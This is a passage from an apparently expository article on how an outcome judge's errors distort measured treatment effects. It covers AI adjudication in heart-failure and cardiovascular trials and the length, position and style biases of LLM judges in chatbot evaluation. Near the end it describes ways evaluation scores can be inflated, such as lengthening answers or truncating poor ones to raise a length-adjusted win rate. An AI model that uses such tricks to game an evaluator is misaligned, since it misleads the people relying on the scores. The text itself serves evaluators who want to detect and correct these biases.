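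If the judge's errors are equal in both arms, a drug that does nothing will show no effect, apart from chance, and a drug that still looks good is probably better than it looks. Equal error is therefore considered safe, which is fair for a trial meant to show that a drug works. But in a trial meant to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than the standard one, or that a new drug causes no extra heart attacks, the judge's errors favor the result the sponsor wants by making the arms look more alike.

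Errors that are equal in both arms also increase the number of patients a trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point effect at the usual significance threshold, a trial with a perfect judge needs about 290 patients per arm. With the judge in the example, it needs about 570, partly because the measured effect is smaller and partly because the false positives add variation.

The shrinkage also holds only on average. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* that some researchers treat their findings as lower bounds because of measurement error, although Loken and Gelman showed in 2017 that ignoring the error can often produce larger effects, especially in small samples. Noisy measurements make the results of small studies vary more, and if researchers publish only the significant results, those will tend to be too large. A team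 that tests twenty chatbot prompts on 50 questions each and keeps the winner should not assume that its judge has understated the improvement.

Adding judges can reduce errors that are equal in both arms if the judges make different mistakes. Kahan and colleagues calculate that three independent assessors, each with a 10% false-positive rate, have a combined rate of 2.8% when the majority decides. If the three always agree, the rate stays at 10%. Three runs of the same AI model on the same record are probably closer to always agreeing than to being independent.

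### Ratios and missed events

Missed events distort ratios much less than they distort differences. Suppose that the depression judge never marked an unrecovered patient as recovered but still missed 15% of recoveries. The measured recovery rates would be 25.5% and 17%. The difference would shrink to 8.5 points, but the ratio would still be the correct 1.5, because the same proportion of recoveries is missing from each arm. The main effect on the ratio would be that fewer events are left to analyse. Now suppose that the judge identified every recovery but wrongly marked 10% of the other patients as recovered. The measured rates would be 37% and 28%, and these false positives would dilute the ratio to 1.32. The hazard ratios of heart trials behave in nearly the same way when events are uncommon.

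False positives matter more when events are rarer, because there are more non-events to misclassify. In *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure*, Cunningham, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested a language-processing model on 4,060 hospitalisations from a trial of influenza vaccines. A committee had attributed 1,074 of these hospitalisations to heart failure. The model's sensitivity was 94% and its specificity 84%. Those rates imply about 1,010 true positives and 480 false positives, so nearly a third of the events it accepted were wrong. If a drug cut true heart failure hospitalisations by 20% and did not affect the others, the cut measured with this model would be about 14%. Further training on half of the trial's hospitalisations raised the model's agreement with the committee from 87% to 93%, about the same as the 94% agreement between committee reviewers.

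In many trials the judge sees only the events that local doctors already suspect. Kahan and colleagues advise against this unless the threshold for suspicion is extremely low, because a case then counts only if both the local doctor and the central reviewer accept it, so any event the doctor overlooks is lost. Suppose that local doctors are right about 90% of events and 90% of non-events, that the central reviewer is right about 95% of each, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In the depression trial, a reviewer who saw every patient would report a difference of 9 points and a ratio of 1.39. A reviewer who saw only suspected recoveries would report a smaller difference, 8.5 points, but a ratio of 1.49, which is much closer to the true 1.5 because two checks let fewer false positives through. The advice is therefore sound for a difference, but the usual practice is easier to defend for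 the hazard ratios of heart trials.

### When the error rates differ between arms

Suppose the drug in the depression trial is also a mild sedative. Some treated patients sleep better without being any less depressed, and the judge counts the better sleep in their notes as a sign of recovery. Its specificity falls to 0.85 in the treated arm and stays at 0.90 in the control arm. It now reports recovery in 36% of treated patients and 25% of controls, a difference of 11 points. If the drug had no effect on depression and 20% recovered in each arm, the judge would report 29% and 25%, a false difference of 4 points.

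Lower sensitivity in the treated arm makes the treatment look less effective. This could happen if treated patients recover but complain about side effects, and the judge counts those complaints as continuing illness. The table gives the results for several combinations of sensitivity and specificity. In every row except the first, the control arm has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90.

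| Judge in the treated arm | True rates, treated and control | Judge's rates, treated and control | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in either arm | 30%, 20% | 30%, 20% | 10 points |
| Same errors as in the control arm | 30%, 20% | 32.5%, 25% | 7.5 points |
| Specificity 0.85 | 30%, 20% | 36%, 25% | 11 points |
| Sensitivity 0.60 | 30%, 20% | 25%, 25% | 0 |
| Sensitivity 0.50 | 30%, 20% | 22%, 25% | −3 points |
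| Specificity 0.85, drug has no effect | 20%, 20% | 29%, 25% | 4 points |

The 11-point result is only one point above the true effect because two errors happened to partly offset each other. The error that was equal in both arms removed 2.5 points, and the drop in specificity added 3.5.

With subscripts 1 for the treated arm and 0 for the control arm, the general formula is

observed difference = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1) × (p₁ − p₀) + (Se₁ − Se₀) × p₁ + (Sp₀ − Sp₁) × (1 − p₁)

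The first term is the real effect, shrunk by the judge's errors. The other two are distortion, and they remain even when the drug has no effect. A gap in sensitivity between the arms is weighted by the proportion of patients who have the outcome, and a gap in specificity by the proportion who do not. If 2% of patients have a heart attack, a gap of one percentage point in specificity changes the measured difference by 0.98 points, about half the event rate, while the same gap in sensitivity changes it by only 0.02 points.

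Even with no false positives, a difference in sensitivity between arms can considerably distort the estimated effect. In *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026), Labrecque imagines a prenatal programme that lowers neonatal deaths from 2.6 to 2.3 per 1,000 births. Hospitals misrecord some of these deaths as stillbirths, 5% where the programme runs and 10% elsewhere. That alone cuts the apparent benefit from 0.3 to about 0.15 per 1,000. If the programme status of some hospitals is also misrecorded, the apparent benefit falls to 0.09.

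A judge's errors can depend on the treatment even when its overall agreement is the same in both arms. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients recover in each arm. In the treated arm, the judge marks all 50 as recovered, along with 10 who did not recover. In the control arm, its only errors are missing 10 of the 50 who recovered. It is right 90% of the time in both arms, but its labels give recovery rates of 60% and 40%. Sensitivity and specificity therefore need to be checked separately in each arm, which is why the unpublished results by treatment arm would have been useful for AIM-MASH.

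The support chatbot described earlier is an extreme case. Its new prompt raised the judge's sensitivity from 0.95 to 1 and cut its specificity from 0.95 to 0. These changes produced the entire false improvement.

### AI judges in three heart trials

Three studies, two of them by largely the same researchers, have compared the hazard ratio from an AI judge with the one from a committee. In each, the researchers had the AI re-judge the suspected events from a finished trial, then recalculated the drug's effect.

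In *Natural Language Processing to Adjudicate Heart Failure Hospitalizations in Global Clinical Trials* (2024), Marti-Castellote, Reeder and colleagues describe HF-NLP, a model that decides whether a hospitalisation was due to heart failure. They developed it on three international trials and tested it on DELIVER, which compared the drug dapagliflozin with a placebo in patients with heart failure. HF-NLP agreed with the committee on 83% of the suspected events.

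Marti-Castellote and colleagues tested Auto-MACE on the PARADISE-MI trial. It combines a refined prompt for OpenAI's o1-mini with a second model that estimates the confidence of each verdict. Its verdicts matched the committee's for 86% of 455 deaths, 84% of 167 possible strokes and 76% of possible heart attacks. Fewer than half of the possible heart attacks received a high-confidence verdict.

Vemulapalli and colleagues developed ADAPT-CEC on one trial and adapted it to a second, EUCLID, using only 20 suspected events of each type. They then tested it on EUCLID's 13,885 suspected events, along with GPT-4 alone and a hybrid in which people judged the 30% of cases where ADAPT-CEC was least certain. ADAPT-CEC identified 86.4% of the committee's events, the hybrid 95.6% and GPT-4 76.3%. All three correctly rejected more than 99% of the non-events.

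| Trial | Judge | Hazard ratio with the AI judge (95% confidence interval) | Hazard ratio with human adjudication (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELIVER | HF-NLP | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) | 0.77 (0.67–0.89) |
| PARADISE-MI | Auto-MACE | 0.91 (0.78–1.07) | 0.90 (0.77–1.05) |
| EUCLID | ADAPT-CEC | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) | 1.02 (0.93–1.13) |
| EUCLID | ADAPT-CEC with human review | 1.04 (0.94–1.15) | 1.02 (0.93–1.13) |
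| EUCLID | GPT-4 | 1.06 (0.95–1.19) | 1.02 (0.93–1.13) |

In EUCLID, GPT-4 missed nearly a quarter of the events but accepted hardly any false ones, so its ratio should have stayed close to the committee's, and it did. The estimate was less precise, with a confidence interval about 16% wider than the committee's on the logarithmic scale used for ratios, roughly as expected from losing a quarter of the events.

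At least one AI judge has matched a committee less closely. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was at best 68% accurate in deciding whether deaths were cardiovascular in data from the drug company Eli Lilly. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.68 in each arm, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 3.6. Newer models would probably do better, but a higher average accuracy would not by itself make the errors equal across arms.

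### Does a reproduced hazard ratio validate the judge?

The table shows that the AI judges gave the same answer about the drug as the committee. How strongly this agreement supports the AI judges' validity depends on what result a bad judge would have produced in the same trial.

In EUCLID, a bad judge could easily have produced the same result. The committee's hazard ratio was 1.02, so there was almost no effect for errors to shrink. A judge that accepted suspected events by coin toss would also produce a ratio near 1 if the arms had similar numbers of suspected events. PARADISE-MI is only slightly more informative. If errors equal in both arms had removed a quarter of the effect, the ratio would have moved from 0.90 to about 0.92, which is indistinguishable from Auto-MACE's 0.91.

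Errors that depend on the treatment arm are easier to detect in these two trials, because a judge that created a false effect would have moved the ratio away from the committee's, and no judge clearly did so. The EUCLID ratios range from 0.98 to 1.06, on both sides of 1 (no effect), but chance could explain much of that spread. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, dropping a quarter of the events at random would typically move the ratio by about 3%, and GPT-4's ratio differs from the committee's by 4%.

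Of the three, only DELIVER can reveal shrinkage, because dapagliflozin had a clear effect. The review article *DELIVER* gives the main result for the trial's 6,263 patients: 16.4% of those on the drug died of cardiovascular causes or had worsening heart failure, against 19.5% of those on placebo. HF-NLP reproduced the effect on hospitalisations almost exactly, even though it disagreed with the committee on one event in six.

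A hypothetical count shows how that can happen. Suppose the placebo arm has 400 real heart failure hospitalisations and 200 look-alikes, and the drug reduces the real ones to 300 but leaves the look-alikes at 200. The true ratio is 0.75. A judge that accepts 85% of the real events and 20% of the look-alikes is right 83% of the time. It counts 380 events on placebo and 295 on the drug, a ratio of 0.78. If the drug also reduces the look-alikes by a quarter, the judge counts 285 events on the drug and the ratio is exactly 0.75. So a judge with 83% agreement would shift the ratio very little, even in a trial with a clear effect. Because both analyses use the same patients, a shift of that size is still easier to notice than the wide confidence intervals suggest. DELIVER is therefore decent evidence that HF-NLP's mistakes did little harm to the trial's result, though it does little to show that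 the disputed verdicts were right.

Events that an adjudication committee rejects as heart failure hospitalisations may well respond to a heart drug. Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024) reanalysed seven double-blind Novartis trials with 46,691 patients in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*. Patients were about as likely to die after a reported heart failure hospitalisation that the committee had rejected as after one it had confirmed. In one of the trials, PARAGON-HF, nearly 92% of the rejections were due to inadequate documentation. Some of the rejected events were probably real, and an AI that correctly accepted them would be scored as wrong if it were judged against the committee's decisions.

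The same study shows that less careful human judges can also reproduce a committee's hazard ratios. Local investigators, the doctors at each trial site, report suspected events before the committee sees them. The committees confirmed 88% to 99% of the cardiovascular deaths that investigators reported, but only 62% to 88% of the heart failure hospitalisations. Even so, the two sets of verdicts gave similar estimates of the treatment effects. For the combined outcome of cardiovascular death or heart failure hospitalisation, one set of estimates explained about 79% of the variation in the other. For hospitalisation alone, it explained 57%, with a wide margin of uncertainty. The investigators' reports gave somewhat more precise estimates for hospitalisation because they contained more events.

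In a blinded trial, a judge can disagree with the committee about a third of the hospitalisations and usually leave the conclusion unchanged, which makes the AI results less surprising. Wandel and colleagues therefore question whether heart failure trials always need a committee. PARAGON-HF was an important exception. The drug's benefit was borderline with the committee's verdicts, but nominally significant with the investigators' verdicts and when experts judged the events again by less strict criteria. A small shift matters most when the evidence is borderline, and regulators will examine the judge most closely in those trials.

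A model that reproduces real effects may also report false ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison in which language models replaced the participants in 156 published studies. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects but, depending on the model, also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Although answering a questionnaire is a different task from judging a medical record, a judge should likewise be tested both on treatments that work, to reveal shrinkage, and on treatments that do not, to reveal false effects. None of the three heart studies tested the same judge on both.

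### Blinding and what it leaves out

Kahan and colleagues assume equal error throughout their analysis because it would generally hold when assessors do not know who received the treatment. The evidence that blinding matters is fairly good. According to *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, earlier reviews found that unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) found only low-certainty evidence of exaggeration when comparing blinded with unblinded trials, but moderate-certainty evidence from studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessment within the same trials. The within-trial comparison is the better test because the patients are the same.

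The size of the problem varies with the outcome. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* looked at cancer trials in which everyone knew which treatment each patient was receiving. Compared with central reviewers, local investigators slightly overestimated the treatment's effect on the time until the cancer progressed, but not its effect on the share of patients whose tumours responded.

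An AI judge can use the treatment as a clue to the outcome, even though it has no stake in the result. Removing every trace of the treatment from hundreds of pages of hospital notes is harder than removing the arm label from the file. Dapagliflozin, for example, makes patients excrete glucose in their urine, so a routine urine test can reveal the arm. A language model's training data may also include articles reporting that the drug prevents heart failure, which might make the model less likely to diagnose heart failure in patients who appear to be taking it. When researchers use a recent model to judge an old trial again, those articles could include the trial's own published results. None of the three heart studies gives any sign that this happened, but a similar hazard ratio would not rule it out for individual patients.

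Even perfect blinding does not help when the treatment changes the evidence, as it did with the liver biopsies. A side effect may resemble the outcome, which is how the sedative came to look like an antidepressant. In a heart trial, a drug that causes swollen ankles or breathlessness could lead a blinded judge to find extra cases of heart failure in the treated arm. A drug that relieves breathlessness without helping the heart could lead the judge to miss cases in that arm.

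The treatment can also change how severe the events are. Suppose that a judge detects 95% of severe heart attacks but only 70% of mild ones, in both arms. A drug prevents no heart attacks but makes many of them milder, so that half are mild in the treated arm and a fifth in the control arm. The judge's sensitivity is 82.5% in the treated arm and 90% in the control arm. If 10% of patients in each arm have a heart attack, the measured rates are 8.25% and 9%, and the drug appears to prevent one heart attack in twelve, when its real benefit is to make heart attacks milder.

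Some treatments change the records themselves. For example, a hospital might randomly give half its doctors an AI tool that drafts their notes, hoping that clearer notes will prevent complications after surgery. A separate AI judge reads the notes and counts the complications. The tool makes the notes fuller, so the judge finds 90% of complications in the tool's arm and 70% in the other. If the true rate is 10% in both arms, the judge reports 9% and 7%, and the tool appears to cause complications. If the tool actually reduces complications to 8%, the judge reports 7.2% against 7%, and a real benefit looks like a slight harm. This can happen even if the judge doesn't know which doctors had the tool, and a panel of surgeons reading the same notes would make the same mistake. The PARAGON-HF rejections suggest that a verdict can depend heavily on paperwork.

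### A check of the errors in each arm

One of the few direct published checks for arm-dependent error in AI judges comes from a randomised trial in China that compared two ways of investigating suspected heart disease, a CT scan alone or a CT scan with an added estimate of blood flow. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the check in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*. They trained a model to read 1,046 transcribed follow-up calls and answer five questions, such as whether the patient had died, been in hospital or taken medication. Trained staff supplied the reference labels from the recordings.

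Across all five questions, the model's sensitivity was 96.9% in the CT-only arm and 98.1% in the other arm, and its specificity was 94.9% and 95.1%. Neither difference was significant. For an outcome that affects 20% of patients, these gaps would distort the difference between the arms by less than a tenth of a percentage point. However, the confidence intervals are compatible with a specificity gap of almost two points, which would distort the difference between the arms by about one and a half points. An error of that size would be harmless in a trial of a drug with a large effect, but it would matter in a trial looking for a two-point improvement.

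Pooling the questions may also hide a problem with one of them. For medication use, the model's agreement with the staff was associated with treatment arm (odds ratio 2.8, P = 0.004). Overall agreement on that question was 96.4%, so the odds ratio corresponds very roughly to 95% agreement in one arm and 98% in the other. The researchers tested many patient characteristics against five outcomes, so the association could be due to chance, but it would deserve a closer look if medication use were the trial's main outcome.

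The staff labelled the same calls that the model read, so this check could find only errors in interpreting them. For invasive examinations of the coronary arteries, the researchers could also compare both sets of labels with the verdicts of a committee that had the medical records. The staff's labels agreed with the committee in only 56% of cases and the model's in 53%, evidently because much of the information was missing or unclear in the calls. If patients in one arm had described their care more fully than those in the other, the medical records might have revealed the difference, but the staff's labels would not.

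### Comparison groups taken from health records

Errors are most likely to differ between arms when the two arms come from different sources. Some trials, particularly of drugs for cancer or rare diseases, give every participant the new drug and take the comparison group from the routine health records of similar patients. *External control arms for rare diseases* notes that regulators have often rejected such comparisons because the patients may differ in ways that affect the outcome, and recommends using indisputable outcomes. AI has made this design more attractive by reducing the cost of reading the records, but outcomes in the comparison group are then judged by AI, while those in the treated group are assessed under a trial protocol.

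Cancer progression is a common example. Trials often report progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. They usually determine growth by RECIST, a set of rules for measuring chosen tumours on successive scans. *A Deep Learning–Enabled Workflow to Estimate Real-World Progression-Free Survival* (2025) explains that these rules are hard to apply to routine records, so researchers rely on what the treating doctor wrote. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* (2025) adds that routine records may be incomplete and reflect local habits, and that such differences are a source of measurement error between trials and routine care.

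The date of progression can be wrong even when the judge is right that it occurred. *From manual clinical criteria to machine learning algorithms* (2025) compared three automated methods of dating brain tumour progression in 92 patients with dates that people had assigned under clinical guidelines. Language processing of radiology reports placed progression 6.9 months earlier on average, computer analysis of the scans placed it 2.6 months earlier, and a method based on steroid prescriptions placed it 5.2 months later. The automated methods found progression in 54% to 78% of patients, compared with 99% under the guidelines.

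If the same shift affected both arms, the gap between them would stay the same. But suppose a drug has no effect, and patients in both the trial and the comparison group typically progress after 10 months. If the trial dates progression correctly, while the AI reading the comparison group's scans dates it 2.6 months too early, the drug appears to delay progression by 2.6 months. With the prescription method, it would appear to hasten progression by 5.2 months.

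Modern language models extract the dates much better, at least when judged against people reading the same records. Flatiron Health, a US company that sells data from cancer patients' records, tested a model based on Anthropic's Claude in 14 types of cancer. Cohen, Krismer and Magee (2025) report in *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* that the model's estimates of progression-free survival were nearly identical to those from trained human readers. This is strong evidence that the model can replace the readers, but it doesn't show that either would match a trial's measurements, because both depend on what a doctor noticed and wrote down. According to Clinical Research News' *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (2025), Flatiron's method requires the treating clinician to confirm that the cancer has progressed,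 rather than relying on a radiologist's report alone. Trial reviewers measuring the same scan might reach a different verdict, or reach the same one sooner.

Flatiron Health warns in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* that variables can be accurate to within a few percentage points and still give the wrong answer to a particular study question, such as how long patients on a certain drug survive, because the errors may be concentrated in the patients who matter for that question.

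*Clinical text mining of the performance status and progression-free survival* reports a median progression-free survival of 7.4 months when people collected the data and 8.0 months when software did, a difference well within the margin of error. But the software found no date for 27 of the 328 patients, and nine of those had died shortly after starting treatment. The researchers had deliberately left dates of death out of the software's input and recommended collecting such cases by hand. Dropping the nine patients would have removed some of the shortest survival times and made the group look healthier, which in a comparison group would make the new drug look less effective.

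Researchers could make the errors more alike by having the same AI read the ordinary clinic notes of both the trial participants and the other patients, instead of using the trial's own measurements for the participants. This would remove differences between the two methods of judging, but differences in care would remain. Trial participants have scans on a fixed schedule, while other patients may wait until they have symptoms, so the same growth could appear in a participant's notes months earlier.

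## Preferences for length, order and style

Treatment sometimes changes the records the judge reads in a drug trial, and it nearly always does in chatbot evaluation, because the judge reads the chatbot's answers and a new prompt or round of training usually changes their length and appearance. The judge may respond to those changes even when the answers are no better.

A judge is biased towards a feature if its score depends on that feature when the quality being measured stays the same. Suppose it compares two equally good answers, only one of which has the feature. The size of the bias is

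b = P(picks the answer with the feature) − P(picks the answer without it)

A judge that declares a tie or splits its choices evenly has a b of 0. One that always picks the answer with the feature has a b of 1, and a negative b means the feature counts against an answer.

Whether a preference is a bias depends on what the study is meant to measure. Bullet points do not make a medical answer more correct, but they may help a hurried patient use it. A judge that rewards them is therefore biased if the study measures correctness, but may not be if it measures usefulness.

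### How experiments isolate each preference

Order is the easiest feature to isolate, because researchers can show the judge the same two answers twice with their positions swapped. The swap doesn't change which answer is better, so a judge that picks whichever answer comes first both times is wrong at least once.

Testing for a length preference requires a longer answer that is no better. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a model expand 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was better. A judge that judges only quality should choose the longer answer in the control pairs but not in the expanded pairs. To test for a style preference, Soumik presented the same content as plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists, and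 showed each pair in both orders.

Rewriting an answer to change one feature tends to change others too. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting the answer twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back. It then compares the two rewrites, so both versions have the side effects of rewriting.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher test, giving the attractive feature to a wrong answer and leaving the correct one plain. This shows whether the judge's preference for the feature is strong enough to override correctness.

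### Findings from 2023 and 2024

Early studies found that AI judges had strong preferences for length, order and style. *Style Over Substance* (2025), first posted in 2023, found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Norman and colleagues report that in earlier work, swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict in 25% to 50% of cases. *From Lists to Emojis* found that links, bold text and emojis also attract higher ratings.

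The clearest evidence that AI judges prefer longer answers came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model with itself, which gives a win rate of 50% by definition. Telling one copy to answer "with as much detail as possible" raised its win rate to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

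People have similar preferences. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) found that length was the main stylistic influence on the votes. Adjusting for length and markdown moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human labels are therefore an imperfect reference for measuring this bias. But people's ratings may track length less closely than those of AI judges. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), both rated how wordy the 25 models were, and the correlation with word count was 0.87 for the AI judges and 0.44 for the people.

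### More recent measurements

Soumik tested five judges in spring 2025. Style bias ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and position bias was at most 0.04. Three judges favored longer answers, with length bias of 0.24 to 0.44, while length bias was close to zero for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a difference of only six verdicts, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could easily be due to chance. In the control set, every judge picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

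The judges may have preferred markdown because it is easier to read. To check, two people, one of them Soumik, read 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the human figure. Two readers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the gap between them and the Gemini models is large. The preference was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing.

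Soumik's result may understate position bias because it was measured with two identical answers, where a judge can notice that they are identical and declare a tie. On real pairs from MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the first position's share of wins was between 0.2 and 19.2 percentage points away from an even split, depending on the judge. The gap was 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Soumik also tested. That corresponds to a bias of about 0.25 on Soumik's scale if there were no ties.

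Order matters most when a judge must choose between answers of similar quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges choose between closely matched summaries of news articles. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the choices. In seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could shift the preference from the first summary to the second.

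A judge's position bias on one task may not predict its bias on another. In Norman and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from an even split. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 908 cases in which the same model's verdict depended on the order, and the model favoured the second position in 794 of them and the first in one. A judge can also reverse its verdict when the order changes and still be able to tell the answers apart. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a sound research design and one with a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time.

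Studies disagree about whether AI judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, always below 0.011, and suggested that the problem has faded. Zarei and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25, and their judges included two of the same models, GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b. In their study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, though it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. Part of this preference is probably legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. But the near-zero correlations are then odd, because longer answers are often more complete and even a fair judge should show some correlation. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their single prompt and measure.

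Reward models can wrongly favour either long or short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on maths problems in which the correct answer was sometimes the long one and sometimes the short one. DeBERTa, an older type of model, was right 84% of the time when the correct answer was long and 50% when it was short. The other four did better when the correct answer was short. One of them was right 56% of the time when it was long and 81% when it was short, perhaps because attempts to remove a bias towards long answers went too far.

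Formatting rarely overrides a clear difference in correctness. In Yin and colleagues' test on maths problems, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the plain correct answer over a professionally formatted wrong one 97.6% of the time, and the smaller Gemma 4 did so 91.2% of the time. When the wrong answer cited invented studies, accuracy fell to 78.8% for Claude and 51.0% for Gemma. Preferences for order and style seem to affect judgments mainly when two answers are close in quality. This matters when comparing two versions of the same chatbot, because their answers are often nearly equal in quality.

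### What debiasing changes

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, from a plain prompt to panels of several models. In position swapping, the judge compares the two answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. Another method has the judge reason step by step before giving a verdict. The "combined" method adds a scoring rubric to this reasoning and runs the prompt in both orders. The table compares the combined method with the plain prompt on 400 pairs from MT-Bench. It also shows length bias, measured on the separate expanded answers.

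| Judge | Agreement with human labels, plain prompt | Agreement, combined method | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 0.40 | 0.32 |

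The combined method raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised it by 7.3 points for Claude. No method made a significant difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the benefit of position swapping depends on the test set. The human labels on MT-Bench include 24% ties, while most judges with a plain prompt declared ties in only 3% or 4% of cases, so a method that produces more ties will match more labels. On LLMBar, one answer in each pair is clearly better, so a tie is always wrong, and position swapping lowered agreement by 6.5 to 11.1 points for three of the judges.

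Higher agreement did not mean less bias, which matters more for estimating treatment effects. With the combined method, four of the five judges favoured longer answers more than before, and Claude's style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Each change is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of a general reduction in bias. A team that chose its judge by agreement alone could choose one that is more easily swayed by a wordy prompt.

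Targeted warnings may work better. Yin and colleagues warned judges about a specific bias before they began, which raised Gemma's accuracy against fabricated citations from 51.0% to 74.8%. Asking a judge to review its own verdict for the bias helped in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. Even after a warning, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the answer with fabricated citations in about 9% of cases.

### When a preference distorts a treatment effect

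A judge's preference for long answers causes arm-dependent error when the treatment changes answer length, even though the judge applies the same rule to every answer. The preference creates no false effect if answers are equally long in both arms.

Suppose a company compares an old and a new prompt on 500 questions. On 200 of them one answer is clearly better, 100 in each direction, and the judge always picks the better one. On the other 300 the answers are equally good, and the judge picks the longer one 70% of the time, a length bias of 0.40. The new prompt is no better than the old one. If it leaves answer length unchanged on average, its answer is the longer one in about half of the 300 equal pairs. It wins about 150 of those plus its 100 clear wins, and the win rate is correct at 50%. If the new prompt makes every answer longer, it wins 210 of the equal pairs and 310 overall, a win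 rate of 62%, and the company wrongly concludes that the prompt is a clear improvement.

The same bias can hide a real benefit. Suppose a prompt makes answers shorter and better, with 125 clear wins, 75 clear losses and 300 close pairs. A fair judge would split the close pairs evenly, giving the prompt a win rate of 55%. This judge gives it only 90 of them, so the prompt wins 215 of 500 pairs, or 43%, and the company rejects it.

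Judges that mark one answer at a time have the same problem. Their error rates can vary with the length of the answer, just as the heart attack judge missed mild cases more often than severe ones. Suppose half of the answers in each arm are truly successful, and the judge's specificity is 0.90 for short answers but 0.80 for long ones. If the treatment raises the share of long answers from 30% to 80%, specificity in that arm falls from 0.87 to 0.82, which creates a false gain of 2.5 percentage points.

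Position bias is easier to handle because the company decides the order. If it shows the new version first in a random half of the comparisons, any preference for the first position helps both versions equally. The company cannot randomize length this way because the length comes with the treatment.

Even when the order of the answers is randomised, the order of other parts of the prompt can affect the judgement. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing the order within the scoring rubric changed which answer came top in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least biased judge it tested.

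### Adjusting for length

Dubois and colleagues proposed a statistical correction that asks what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, of the form

P(model wins) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. The first term is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and the last allows for some instructions being harder than others. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is its standard deviation, and φ is the strength of the length preference. The tanh function flattens out, so an extra 100 words count for less when the gap is already large. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

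The correction removed most of the gain from asking for more detail, lowering the baseline model's win rate with that instruction from 64.3% to 51.6%. Across models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite significant (P = 0.07). Arena voters also like long answers, so the higher correlation suggests that the judge's preference for length was stronger than theirs.

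The method works best when each model gives a mix of longer and shorter answers than the baseline. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. A prompt that encourages longer answers can easily make every answer longer than the old prompt did. The regression then has no answers of equal length to learn from and has to extrapolate.

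The adjusted score can still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's adjusted win rate from 23% to 29% just by changing the requested length. Dubois and colleagues found that truncating GPT-4's poor answers to a few characters could raise its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% under a simple version of the correction. A safeguard in the final version reduced that to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted figure.

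### When the extra length is useful

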